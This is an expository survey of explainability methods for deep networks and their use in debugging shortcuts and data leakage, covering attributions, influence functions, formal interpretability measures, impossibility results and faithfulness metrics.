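# Degrees of explainability in deep networks and the use of explanations for debugging

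## What explanations of a network are, and how shortcuts and leaked data arise

A deep neural network is a function made of layers of simple units connected by a very large number of adjustable weights. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones (its activations), and the last layer gives the output, which for a classifier is a score for each class. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples, so the network learns whatever rule achieves that fit rather than one a person wrote down.

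A deep network can be very accurate while its weights show almost nothing about which features of an input mattered. An explanation is an account of why a network gives an output, in terms of inputs, concepts, training examples or internal parts. Explanations vary in how much of a behaviour they account for, from nearly all of it to a small part, and in who can understand them, from a radiologist to only the engineer who produced them. People want explanations for many reasons, but the one considered here is debugging, which means finding out that a network gets right answers for bad reasons and repairing it.

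### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines these contributions relative to a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image. Attributions for images are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender added a watermark to every photograph in a set of faces, usually a bolder one on the smiling faces, and then trained a network to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, and in some pictures they barely highlighted the mouth.

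One of the simplest ways to compute such scores is gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one part of the input, such as a pixel's brightness, $S$ is the score of the class in question, and the derivative is the rate at which $S$ changes for a small change in $x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if $x_i$ were set to zero.

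Multiplying the gradient by the input can change which input ranks as most important. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy model of two investments, whose total value in ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which correctly ranks the second investment higher by how much an extra dollar would add. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which correctly ranks the first higher by how much it contributes to the final capital.

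The contributions add up exactly in this example because it is linear. Deep networks are not, so gradient times input can give badly wrong estimates. Many units output zero whenever their input is below a threshold, and their gradient there is also zero. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when its two inputs go from 0 to −1, yet gradient times input assigns both inputs a contribution of zero.

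Pixels are also an awkward unit for explanations, because people don't think of a zebra in pixels. A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a concept a person has named. To build one for "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and record the network's activations at one layer for both sets. They then fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector. If a small step along this vector raises the zebra score for a picture, the network's output for that picture is sensitive to stripes. The concept's score for the zebra class is the share of zebra pictures for which this holds. Kim and colleagues point out that any set of pictures yields a vector, even a meaningless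 one, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half.

Both of these kinds take the trained network as given. A training-point ranking goes back a step, and orders the training examples by their influence on one prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a counterfactual: how would this prediction change if a certain example had been absent from training? Retraining once per example would answer it, at a hopeless cost. They estimate the answer instead from the effect of giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight:

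$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the two gradients are its rates of change with respect to the weights at the test case and at the training example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ changes the loss on the test case by roughly $-I/n$. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the changes Koh and Liang measured when they removed examples and retrained. The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have, but Koh and Liang found the estimates informative for deep networks too.

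Their small example is a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. One training image of a 7 made the correct answer less likely for a test image of a 7, because the two images looked so different. The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers, so it is easy to misread. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the network's confidence in its prediction.

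A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that would change the network's decision. For an unsmiling face from Delzer and Bender's collection, it would be the same picture with the smallest realistic alteration that changes the decision to "smiling". A changed mouth would be reassuring, but in one of their examples the mouth stays the same and the watermark gets bolder. The alteration has to be realistic because an almost invisible pattern of noise can also flip a network's decision, and a person learns nothing from it about the concepts the network uses.

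The last kind is common with language models, the networks that process and produce text. It is used because single units are often hard to name. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) explains that one unit may react to several seemingly unrelated concepts, several units may react to the same one, and a network probably represents more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of units, called latents. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations while keeping only a few latents active at a time, in the hope that each latent will have one meaning. In a hypothetical case, a layer with 4,000 units might get 60,000 latents, of which a few dozen are active on any one word. A researcher reads the passages on which a latent is most active, sees that they are all legal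 citations, and names it accordingly. The name is a guess, and the latent may also respond to things other than legal citations.

### Shortcuts and leaked data

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection with the task, so it fails elsewhere. Many researchers call relying on shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face.

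*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) isolates the mechanism in a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once stars and moons could appear in the other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fit the training data (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended one. The outcome also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position.

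*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two origins of unwanted correlations, using the task of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Some correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time over water, so a network can classify many birds correctly by looking at the background. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when all the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. Either kind of correlation is spurious only relative to a task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be proper evidence.

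Networks often use the shortcut partly because ordinary training rewards correct labels regardless of how the network arrives at them. Steinmann and colleagues add that training tends to favour the cue that is easier to learn or less noisy in the data at hand, and the shortcut is often both. Very large networks can also memorise the few training examples in which the shortcut fails, which removes the pressure to learn anything better.

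Data leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not be available in real use, inflating measured performance. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a case in which researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but images of the same patients were in both the training set and the test set. A network can then score well by recognising patients.

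The two faults differ in where the trouble lies. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray is a shortcut: if one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, the tag predicts the disease. The tag will still be there in real use, so in the strict sense nothing has leaked. What does not carry over to a new hospital is the tie between tag and disease. With the duplicated patients there may be no improper cue in any single image, and a heatmap might rest on perfectly respectable tissue. The fault is in the split, and the first repair is to put all of a patient's images on the same side of it. Moving X-rays between the two sets would do nothing about the tag. (A training-point ranking ought, in principle, to be better than a heatmap at exposing the patients, by placing other images of the same person near the top.)

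Some cases fit the definitions of both a shortcut and leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used blood-pressure medication as an input for predicting high blood pressure, and Nakayama, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle*, mention models that predicted sepsis from a prescription for antibiotics. A treatment recorded after the diagnosis is leaked information, because it does not exist yet when a new patient arrives. It is also a shortcut, because it predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Authors also disagree about where the border lies. Nakayama and colleagues list the hospital as a shortcut, separately from leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a well-known case in which pneumonia models failed to carry over between hospitals, and they count it as leakage because the test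 images did not represent the population the claim was about.

### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

The standard safeguard in machine learning is the held-out test. Researchers split their data at random, train a network on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images in two classes, A and B, in the proportions that Delzer and Bender use. Most images in class B have a watermark, and most in class A do not. A network that uses only the watermark predicts B when it is present and A when it is absent.

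| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, no watermark | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| Class A, watermark | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Class B, no watermark | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Class B, watermark | 490 | 490 | 100% |

Ordinary accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on each combination of class and shortcut, with every combination counting equally. Here it is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination where the network does worst, which here is 0%.

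If 200 of the images are held out at random, about 196 will follow the shortcut and 4 will break it, because they come from the same collection. The network will therefore score about 98% again. A network that used the proper cue but misclassified 3% of the images in every group would score 97%, and so would appear worse. A larger test set from the same source would measure accuracy on this mix of images more precisely, but not whether the network uses the proper cue.

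Real networks behave much like the imaginary one. In one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the network must judge whether a small square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation (held-out images used for choosing between versions of a network). Their network reached 97.5% ordinary accuracy on the validation set, but its average group accuracy was 49.7% and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. It got 195 images right, and its five errors included all four images that broke the shortcut. On a separate test set with equal groups, its accuracy was 51.1%. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, so it had memorised the sixteen training images that broke the shortcut, and breaking down training accuracy by group would not have revealed the problem.

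Group accuracies on fresh data expose the fault, but only to someone who already suspects the background and has labelled the images by it. Even then, with two validation images in each rare group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points. Explanations are attractive because they might lead someone to suspect the background without being told to look for it.

### What debugging involves

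Debugging a network means detecting a problem, locating its cause, correcting it and checking again. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes this as a loop for image networks. An analyst looks through attributions or pictures of learned concepts for signs of an unwanted cue, then labels images that contain it. A concept vector fitted to those images helps to mark the cue's location in each one. The analyst then changes the network, either by acting on the vector's direction in its activations or by training it to disregard the marked regions. The last step measures the network's performance on test images with the cue inserted, and how strongly its attributions still focus on the cue.

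Pahde and colleagues focus mostly on labelling, which takes the most human time. They rank all images by how far their activations extend along the concept vector, have a person inspect the top of the list and correct the labels, and then refit the vector. To fix leakage, researchers usually change the data by removing the offending input or redoing the split, then retrain and re-evaluate the network.

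*Reveal to Revise* repeats its loop until it can detect no more weaknesses. This is a sensible stopping point but a slightly worrying one, because the loop also ends when the detection method misses a remaining shortcut. Much therefore depends on three questions. How much of a network's behaviour does an explanation capture, and how easily can a person use it? Do explanations lead people to shortcuts and leaks that they would otherwise have missed? Do networks corrected with the help of explanations perform better where the shortcut no longer holds? Even if the answer to the second question is yes, the answer to the third may be no, because someone can discover that a network relies on a watermark and still fail to train it to stop.

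## Definitions of degree, and theorems on what attributions can show

How much an explanation captures and how easily a person can use it need separate measures. A printout of all of a network's weights accounts for everything the network does but nobody can use it, while the remark "it looks at the watermark" is easy to use but may leave out most of what the network does. Theorists have proposed quite a few measures, and they disagree about what to measure and about who or what is supposed to understand the explanation.

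### Definitions that depend on an observer

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. (Other researchers use "simulatability" more loosely, for how well someone who has an explanation can predict the outputs.) A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training provably converges to a single solution for a linear model, but Lipton notes that there is no such guarantee for deep learning.

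Simulatability is a matter of degree because it depends on what counts as a "reasonable time". Lipton concedes that this is subjective, though human limits are tight enough that the ambiguity might span only a few orders of magnitude. Simulatability also depends on whether one measures the size of the model or the number of steps in a prediction. A decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions about each input can have more than a million end points, yet each prediction takes only twenty steps. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, since a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

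*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, makes the observer explicit by adopting Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This degree has no unit, and it can be high for a radiologist and low for the patient when both look at the same heatmap. The definition also requires understanding the cause. Someone who has watched a network for long enough may learn to predict its outputs well without knowing what produces them, and so would not understand them in this sense. The survey also defends incomplete explanations on the grounds that most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang.

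*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines three criteria, only the last of which depends on the audience. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the real relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. Simple models usually allow high descriptive accuracy but may predict complex data poorly, while deep networks tend to predict such data well but allow lower descriptive accuracy.

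Suppose the imaginary watermark network, which is 98% accurate, sorts smiling faces from unsmiling ones. A heatmap that highlights the watermark has high descriptive accuracy. It is highly relevant to the engineer who has to repair the network, but useless to a psychologist who hoped to learn about smiles. Murdoch and colleagues remark that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when someone audits a model. Debugging is a clear case of this, because the engineer needs an accurate description of the bad rule the network learned.

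### Error reduction in a receiving model

None of these definitions produces a number. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, get one by making the human optional. They consider a procedure that passes information $I$ to a receiving model $M$, which may be a person, a linear model or anything else that can do the task. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

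$$e_{M(I)} \le \delta \cdot e_M$$

where $e_M$ is the receiver's expected error without the information and $e_{M(I)}$ its expected error with it, both on a chosen distribution of data. Suppose a simple classifier errs on 20% of cases unaided and on 15% with the information. Since 15 is 0.75 times 20, the procedure is 0.75-interpretable. It also satisfies the inequality for every larger δ, so the interesting figure is the smallest one that works. A δ near 0 is best, a δ of 1 means that the information made no difference, and above 1 it did harm. The receiver must also be able to use what it gets. A linear model can take on new weights or new inputs, but a remark about how two inputs interact is of no use to it.

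Dhurandhar and colleagues calculate δ for several existing results. In one, a linear model predicted medical costs from 32 broad groups of diagnoses, with an error of 103.64% of average spending. Adding 19 finer groups, chosen by a stepwise procedure, reduced the error to 95.83%, which gives a δ of 0.925. A complex model with 264 groups had an error of 96.52%, slightly worse than the improved linear model. This doesn't affect δ, which compares the receiver only with its own earlier performance. In another case, the receiver was an engineer at a semiconductor plant who used a list of at most four rules to find and fix a fault in some gas flows. The share of failed wafers fell from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 0.95.

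The framework also measures robustness with a second number, γ, which compares how much the receiver's error grows on altered test data with and without the information. One training method meant to make networks harder to fool had a δ of 1.27 and a γ of 0.8 on handwritten digits, so it reduced accuracy somewhat while improving robustness somewhat.

δ is difficult to use for debugging because it measures usefulness for the task, which can be very different from understanding the network. The general definition doesn't require the information to come from a complex model, so a thousand extra labelled images would count as an interpretation, though a narrower version of the definition does require it. δ also depends on the test data. Suppose a receiver guesses whether faces are smiling, with 50% errors, and is then given the true explanation of the imaginary network, that a watermark means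 "smiling". On the original collection, its errors fall to 2%, so δ is 0.04. On a test set with equal numbers of every combination of smile and watermark, its errors stay at 50% and δ is 1, even though the explanation is just as true of the network.

The discrepancy disappears if an error means disagreeing with the network's output rather than with the correct label. The watermark rule then brings the receiver's errors to zero on both sets, and the formula measures simulatability in the looser sense, which seems much closer to what someone looking for shortcuts needs.

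### Scoring the text of an explanation

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) proposes a Degree of Explainability (DoX) that a program can compute from text alone. The metric is based on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that to explain is to answer questions intending to produce understanding. A text has a high DoX if it answers many basic questions about what needs explaining.

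The calculation begins with a list of aspects, the things to explain. In one of their examples the aspects are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom. The program combines each aspect with question types such as why, how, what and when, which gives "archetypal" questions like "What is angina?". It then breaks the text into small clauses and finds the ones that concern each aspect. A language model turns questions and clauses into vectors, and the similarity of two vectors serves as a relevance score between 0 and about 1. The program drops near-duplicate clauses and those that score below a threshold, for which Sovrano and Vitali found 0.15 to work well, and adds up the rest. If $P(a,q)$ is this sum for aspect $a$ and question type $q$, then

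$$\text{average DoX} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{a \in A} P(a,q)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of aspects and $|Q|$ the number of question types. A sentence about an article's acceptance by a journal scores 0 on the heart list. A sentence saying that angina occurs when part of the heart gets too little oxygen scores 0.29 on average. It does best on questions about causes and effects, with 0.57 for "why" and 0.59 for "what effect", and gets nothing for "who" or "when". Because relevance adds up over clauses, the score has no upper limit, and a long text on the right subjects will have a high one.

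Sovrano and Vitali tested the measure on two systems, a neural network that approves or rejects loans and a tree-based model that predicts heart disease. With one of the two language models they tried, adding an explanation method's output to the bare decision raised the average DoX from 0.46 to 1.52 for the loan system and from 0.53 to 1.49 for the heart disease system.

They then drew on two user studies. In the loan study, 103 people took a multiple-choice quiz, about half with the ordinary explanation page and half with an interactive version that used 58 background web pages. The richer material had a DoX of 18.75, against 1.19 for the ordinary page, and its users did better (p = 0.007). In the heart study, 89 students took part, and users did better with each of three ways of presenting 103 background web pages than with the ordinary page (p-values from 0.0002 to 0.02). The DoX was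 21.59 with the background pages and 0.21 with the ordinary page.

This evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The comparisons cover only the quiz questions that the ordinary page could not answer, so only one group had the answers available. The aspects used to calculate DoX also came from the quizzes. The studies compared very little text with dozens of web pages, so they provide little evidence that a modest rise in DoX means a modest rise in understanding. Many of the questions, such as "What is LDL?", were not about the model.

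More important for debugging, DoX assumes the text is correct. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge this and treat truthfulness as a separate property. A fluent but false paragraph on how the curve of the mouth determines the face network's decisions could score as high as a correct paragraph about the watermark, or higher if it were longer.

### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the network, and faithfulness comes in two strengths. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer are also close to the network's activations, on inputs from a stated distribution. For example, one program may add the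 numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Each is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the other, but a poor explanation of how the other works.

The gap matters when a network relies on a shortcut. On the imaginary collection of faces, the explanation based on the mouth agrees with the watermark network on 98% of images, so a test of behaviour on that collection would rate a false explanation highly. A test of behaviour on images with a smile and no watermark would expose it, but somebody has to think of making them. Comparing internal steps could in principle expose it without such images, but a heatmap or an English sentence usually implies nothing definite about the activations at layer seven, so there is nothing to compare them with.

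Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "to the extent" makes explanatory faithfulness a matter of degree without fixing how to measure the degree. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, supply a measure. They divide the model into components and require that someone could rebuild each component from its explanation alone, up to a tolerance:

$$d(f, \hat f) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every component } f$$

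Here $\hat f$ is the rebuilt component and $d$ is a chosen measure of the difference between two functions. The description "a mathematical function" is true of any component, but it fails the test because nobody could rebuild a component from it. If every component passes with zero error, the rebuilt parts together reproduce the behaviour of the whole network. If ε is positive, small errors may build up from one layer to the next.

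Faithfulness is no longer a yes-or-no matter on this account, but nor is it a fixed property of the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues call it "relative rather than absolute", because the interpreter picks $d$ and ε. The interpreter also picks the inputs. Measuring the difference only on natural images would tell someone whether the explanation fits what the network ordinarily does, while measuring it on deliberately altered activations would test whether the explanation has the causes right. Efficient ways to measure all this on large networks are still to come. (Researchers already use cruder scores, for instance by deleting the parts of an input that an attribution ranks highest.)

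### Ranking kinds of model by the cost of explaining them

Another approach ranks kinds of model instead of explanations. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked whether the common belief that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart. They fix a question about a model's decision on one input and compare how much computation it takes to answer for each kind of model in the worst case. One kind is more "c-interpretable" than another for that question if answering it for the first kind falls in a strictly lower complexity class. All the models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

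| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs settle it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
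| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. The other labels mark problems for which they expect no polynomial-time method to exist, with Σ₂ᵖ above NP and #P harder still. The question about flipping is easy for a linear model. One can rank the inputs by how strongly their present values support the decision, flip the top k, and check whether the decision changes. This method fails for a neural network because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Finding a counterfactual explanation requires searching for inputs to flip, which for neural networks is intractable in the worst case.

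These results mostly support the folk belief. Neural networks are never easier to explain than trees or linear models, though they tie with linear models on the counting question. Even there, linear models allow a fast approximate count, and under standard assumptions neural networks do not. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also compare networks of different depth, using a finer theory of complexity, and find for instance that networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable than networks with 36. That result covers only the question about flipping, applies only to weights of limited precision, and depends on a further unproved assumption about complexity classes.

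Later work finds less regular patterns. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that various explanations are tractable to compute for combinations of a few decision trees, but not for combinations of a few linear models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that the computational complexity of explaining models that add up a separate term for each input depends on which values the inputs may take, unlike for trees or neural networks.

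These rankings do not take human understanding into account, and Barceló and colleagues do not offer theirs as the definitive notion of interpretability. The rankings also describe the worst case, so a particular network may be far easier to explain than its class. For someone debugging a single network, they mainly show that no method can be guaranteed to find the smallest decisive change quickly in every network.

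### What complete and linear attributions cannot settle

Attribution methods avoid that compute-intensive search by computing one score for each part of the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a large family of these methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model.

The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline (or its average output over that distribution, if the baseline is a distribution of inputs).

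$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

In this formula, $\phi_j$ is the score of input part $j$, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per input part, each part gets the score it would get if its term were the entire model. Two of the most popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features.

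The theorem concerns how the model would behave if one feature changed within some range around its present value. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range, and that the class of models is flexible enough that behaviour inside the range does not determine behaviour outside it. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are flexible enough, and neural networks easily produce them.

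A made-up loan model is enough to see the proof idea. Its score is a term for income plus a term for debt, and an applicant who earns 50,000 wants to know whether earning a little more would help. The baseline income is 20,000. Here are two possible versions of the income term, with straight lines between the points:

| Income | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
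| 45,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 50,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 55,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Earning more helps under version A and hurts under version B. By linearity, the debt term does not affect the score for income. By completeness, that score is 0.60 minus 0.40, or 0.20, in both versions, even though they warrant opposite advice. If the baseline is a distribution, one can change the two versions at incomes far from 50,000 until their averages over it are equal, and the scores for income will again be the same.

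Now take any rule for turning attributions into advice, and suppose that on seeing 0.20 for income it answers "earn more" with probability $p$. It does so for both versions. Its sensitivity, the rate of "earn more" it can guarantee whenever that is right, is then at most $p$. Its specificity, the rate of "don't" it can guarantee whenever that is right, is at most $1-p$. So

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

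and a weighted coin does equally well without looking at the model.

The argument also applies to shortcuts. A third version of the income term could be flat at 0.60 between 45,000 and 55,000, and income would still score 0.20 although small changes in it would not affect the output. A fourth could equal 0.60 at both the baseline and the applicant's income but slope steeply between them and around the applicant's income, and income would score zero. A shortcut cue with a high attribution may therefore be locally irrelevant, and one with zero attribution may still affect the output.

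The theorem is about worst-case guarantees over all models in the class. It rules out a general assurance that attributions won't mislead, but it doesn't establish how often they mislead on networks that people actually train.

Complete attributions also give the exact difference in output between the input and the baseline. If the baseline for a watermarked face is the same picture without the watermark, integrated gradients gives zero to every unchanged pixel, and the scores of the watermark's pixels add up to its effect on the output. But someone has to suspect the watermark already to choose that baseline, and that person could get the same total by running the network on both pictures and subtracting the outputs.

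The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not a complete method. The gradient gives the direction of the output's change for a small enough change in the input, but it may be useless for larger changes, as with units that output zero below a threshold. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, because they behave the same way everywhere. In the example of the two investments from Ancona and colleagues, dividing an investment's score by the money in it gives its growth factor, which is enough to predict the effect of adding or removing money. For any model, one can also change a feature and run the model again. Enough such queries give reliable answers, though this can take about 20,000 evaluations. That is practical for one named feature, but the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues apply to searching through all combinations of features.

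### Whether the degrees fit on one scale

Gauderis and colleagues come closest to a common unit, because they express both how much an explanation captures and how hard it is to take in as lengths in bits:

$$L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it. The printout of weights is enormous but needs no corrections, while the remark about the watermark is tiny and may need many. Gauderis and colleagues can compute part of an explanation's length from the structure of the model, but the length of the part that connects the pieces to human concepts depends on what the reader already knows. They set a minimum for faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it, rather than adding the two terms.

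The other measures are harder to reconcile because they rank the same explanations differently. Rescaling δ, which is a ratio of errors, and DoX, which is a sum with no upper limit, would be easy, but it would not change the rankings. The false story about the mouth can score higher than the true one on DoX, but it scores lower on faithfulness. The printout of weights is perfectly faithful but scores very poorly on simulatability.

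Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, accept that there are many definitions and use two axes. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns how well one can connect that structure to knowledge of the subject. They consider the two correlated and both defined by the user, and they think explainability always requires some interpretability. A physicist may see what pattern a unit responds to without knowing what that pattern corresponds to in physics.

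Explanations can still be partly ordered once the reader, the data and the question about the network are fixed. One explanation is better than another if it is at least as faithful and at least as easy for that reader to use, and better in at least one of these respects. If one is more faithful and the other is easier to use, their order depends on how much faithfulness the reader would give up for ease of use. An engineer looking for a shortcut the network has learned would probably give up very little.

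## Scoring how faithful and complete an explanation is

A program can score an explanation without anyone knowing the correct one. It alters the input or the network in a way that should matter if the explanation is correct, then measures how much the output changes. These scores are easy to compute, and papers on explanation methods commonly report several. Their meaning depends heavily on how the program alters the input or the network.

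### Deleting and restoring parts of the input

Suppose a network is 0.95 confident that a film review is positive, and an attribution gives its highest scores to the phrase "a joy from start to finish". Without the phrase, the confidence falls to 0.40. With the phrase alone, it is 0.80. Two common scores express this as differences:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = 0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55 \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15$$

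High comprehensiveness is good because the network loses a lot of confidence without the phrase. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it measures the confidence that the phrase alone does not supply. A phrase can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. If the review also contained "the best film of the year", and either phrase was enough for the network, deleting one might lower the confidence only to 0.93. Comprehensiveness would then be only 0.02, even though the network does use the phrase.

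Both scores also depend on how many words count as the top part. Deletion and insertion curves, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits to Petsiuk and colleagues, avoid that choice by trying every size. For deletion, a program removes parts of the input from the highest-ranked down and plots the model's confidence. Suppose the confidence is 0.95, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 after it has removed 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the words. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.30. A random order might give 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, with an area of 0.59. The smaller area shows that the attribution is much better than chance. For insertion, the program starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a large area is good.

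*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says these curves have the advantage of needing no human annotation, but warns that both depend on what replaces the missing parts, which varies between papers. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) removes pixels in 100 steps and fills them with the average colour of the dataset. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) sets removed pixels to zero for deletion, starts from a blurred picture for insertion, and subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area for a single score. Because such scores are sensitive to the settings, it repeats the evaluation with another kind of replacement. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the text at a time and records how often the answer changes, instead of how far the confidence falls.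 A better explanation then has a larger deletion area and a smaller insertion area, so it's worth checking what the vertical axis measures before comparing two papers.

According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the network's confidence along that particular sequence of altered images. The network may still process those images differently from the original, so the paper optimises heatmaps directly for the insertion score and then examines the hidden computation behind the result.

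### Altered inputs and retraining

A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike any image in the network's training data. If the network's confidence drops, the hole may have covered something important, or the network may respond erratically to holes.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers remove the parts of every image that an attribution ranks highest, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with holes, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the missing parts carried information. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe two drawbacks. Every attribution method needs its own retraining, which takes a lot of compute. The new network can also learn from the position of the holes. Suppose a method always keeps the left half of a smiling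 face and the right half of an unsmiling one. A network trained on the remaining halves can infer the label from which side is missing, so the method will score very well without identifying anything about smiles.

ROAR can also give a bad score to a heatmap that correctly reveals a shortcut. Suppose a heatmap highlights the watermark for the imaginary network that classifies faces only by their watermark. ROAR erases the watermark and trains a new network, which learns to use the mouth and reaches 97% accuracy. Because accuracy has barely changed, the correct heatmap scores badly. Retraining measures whether the rest of the image contains enough information about the label, and the original network may never have used that information.

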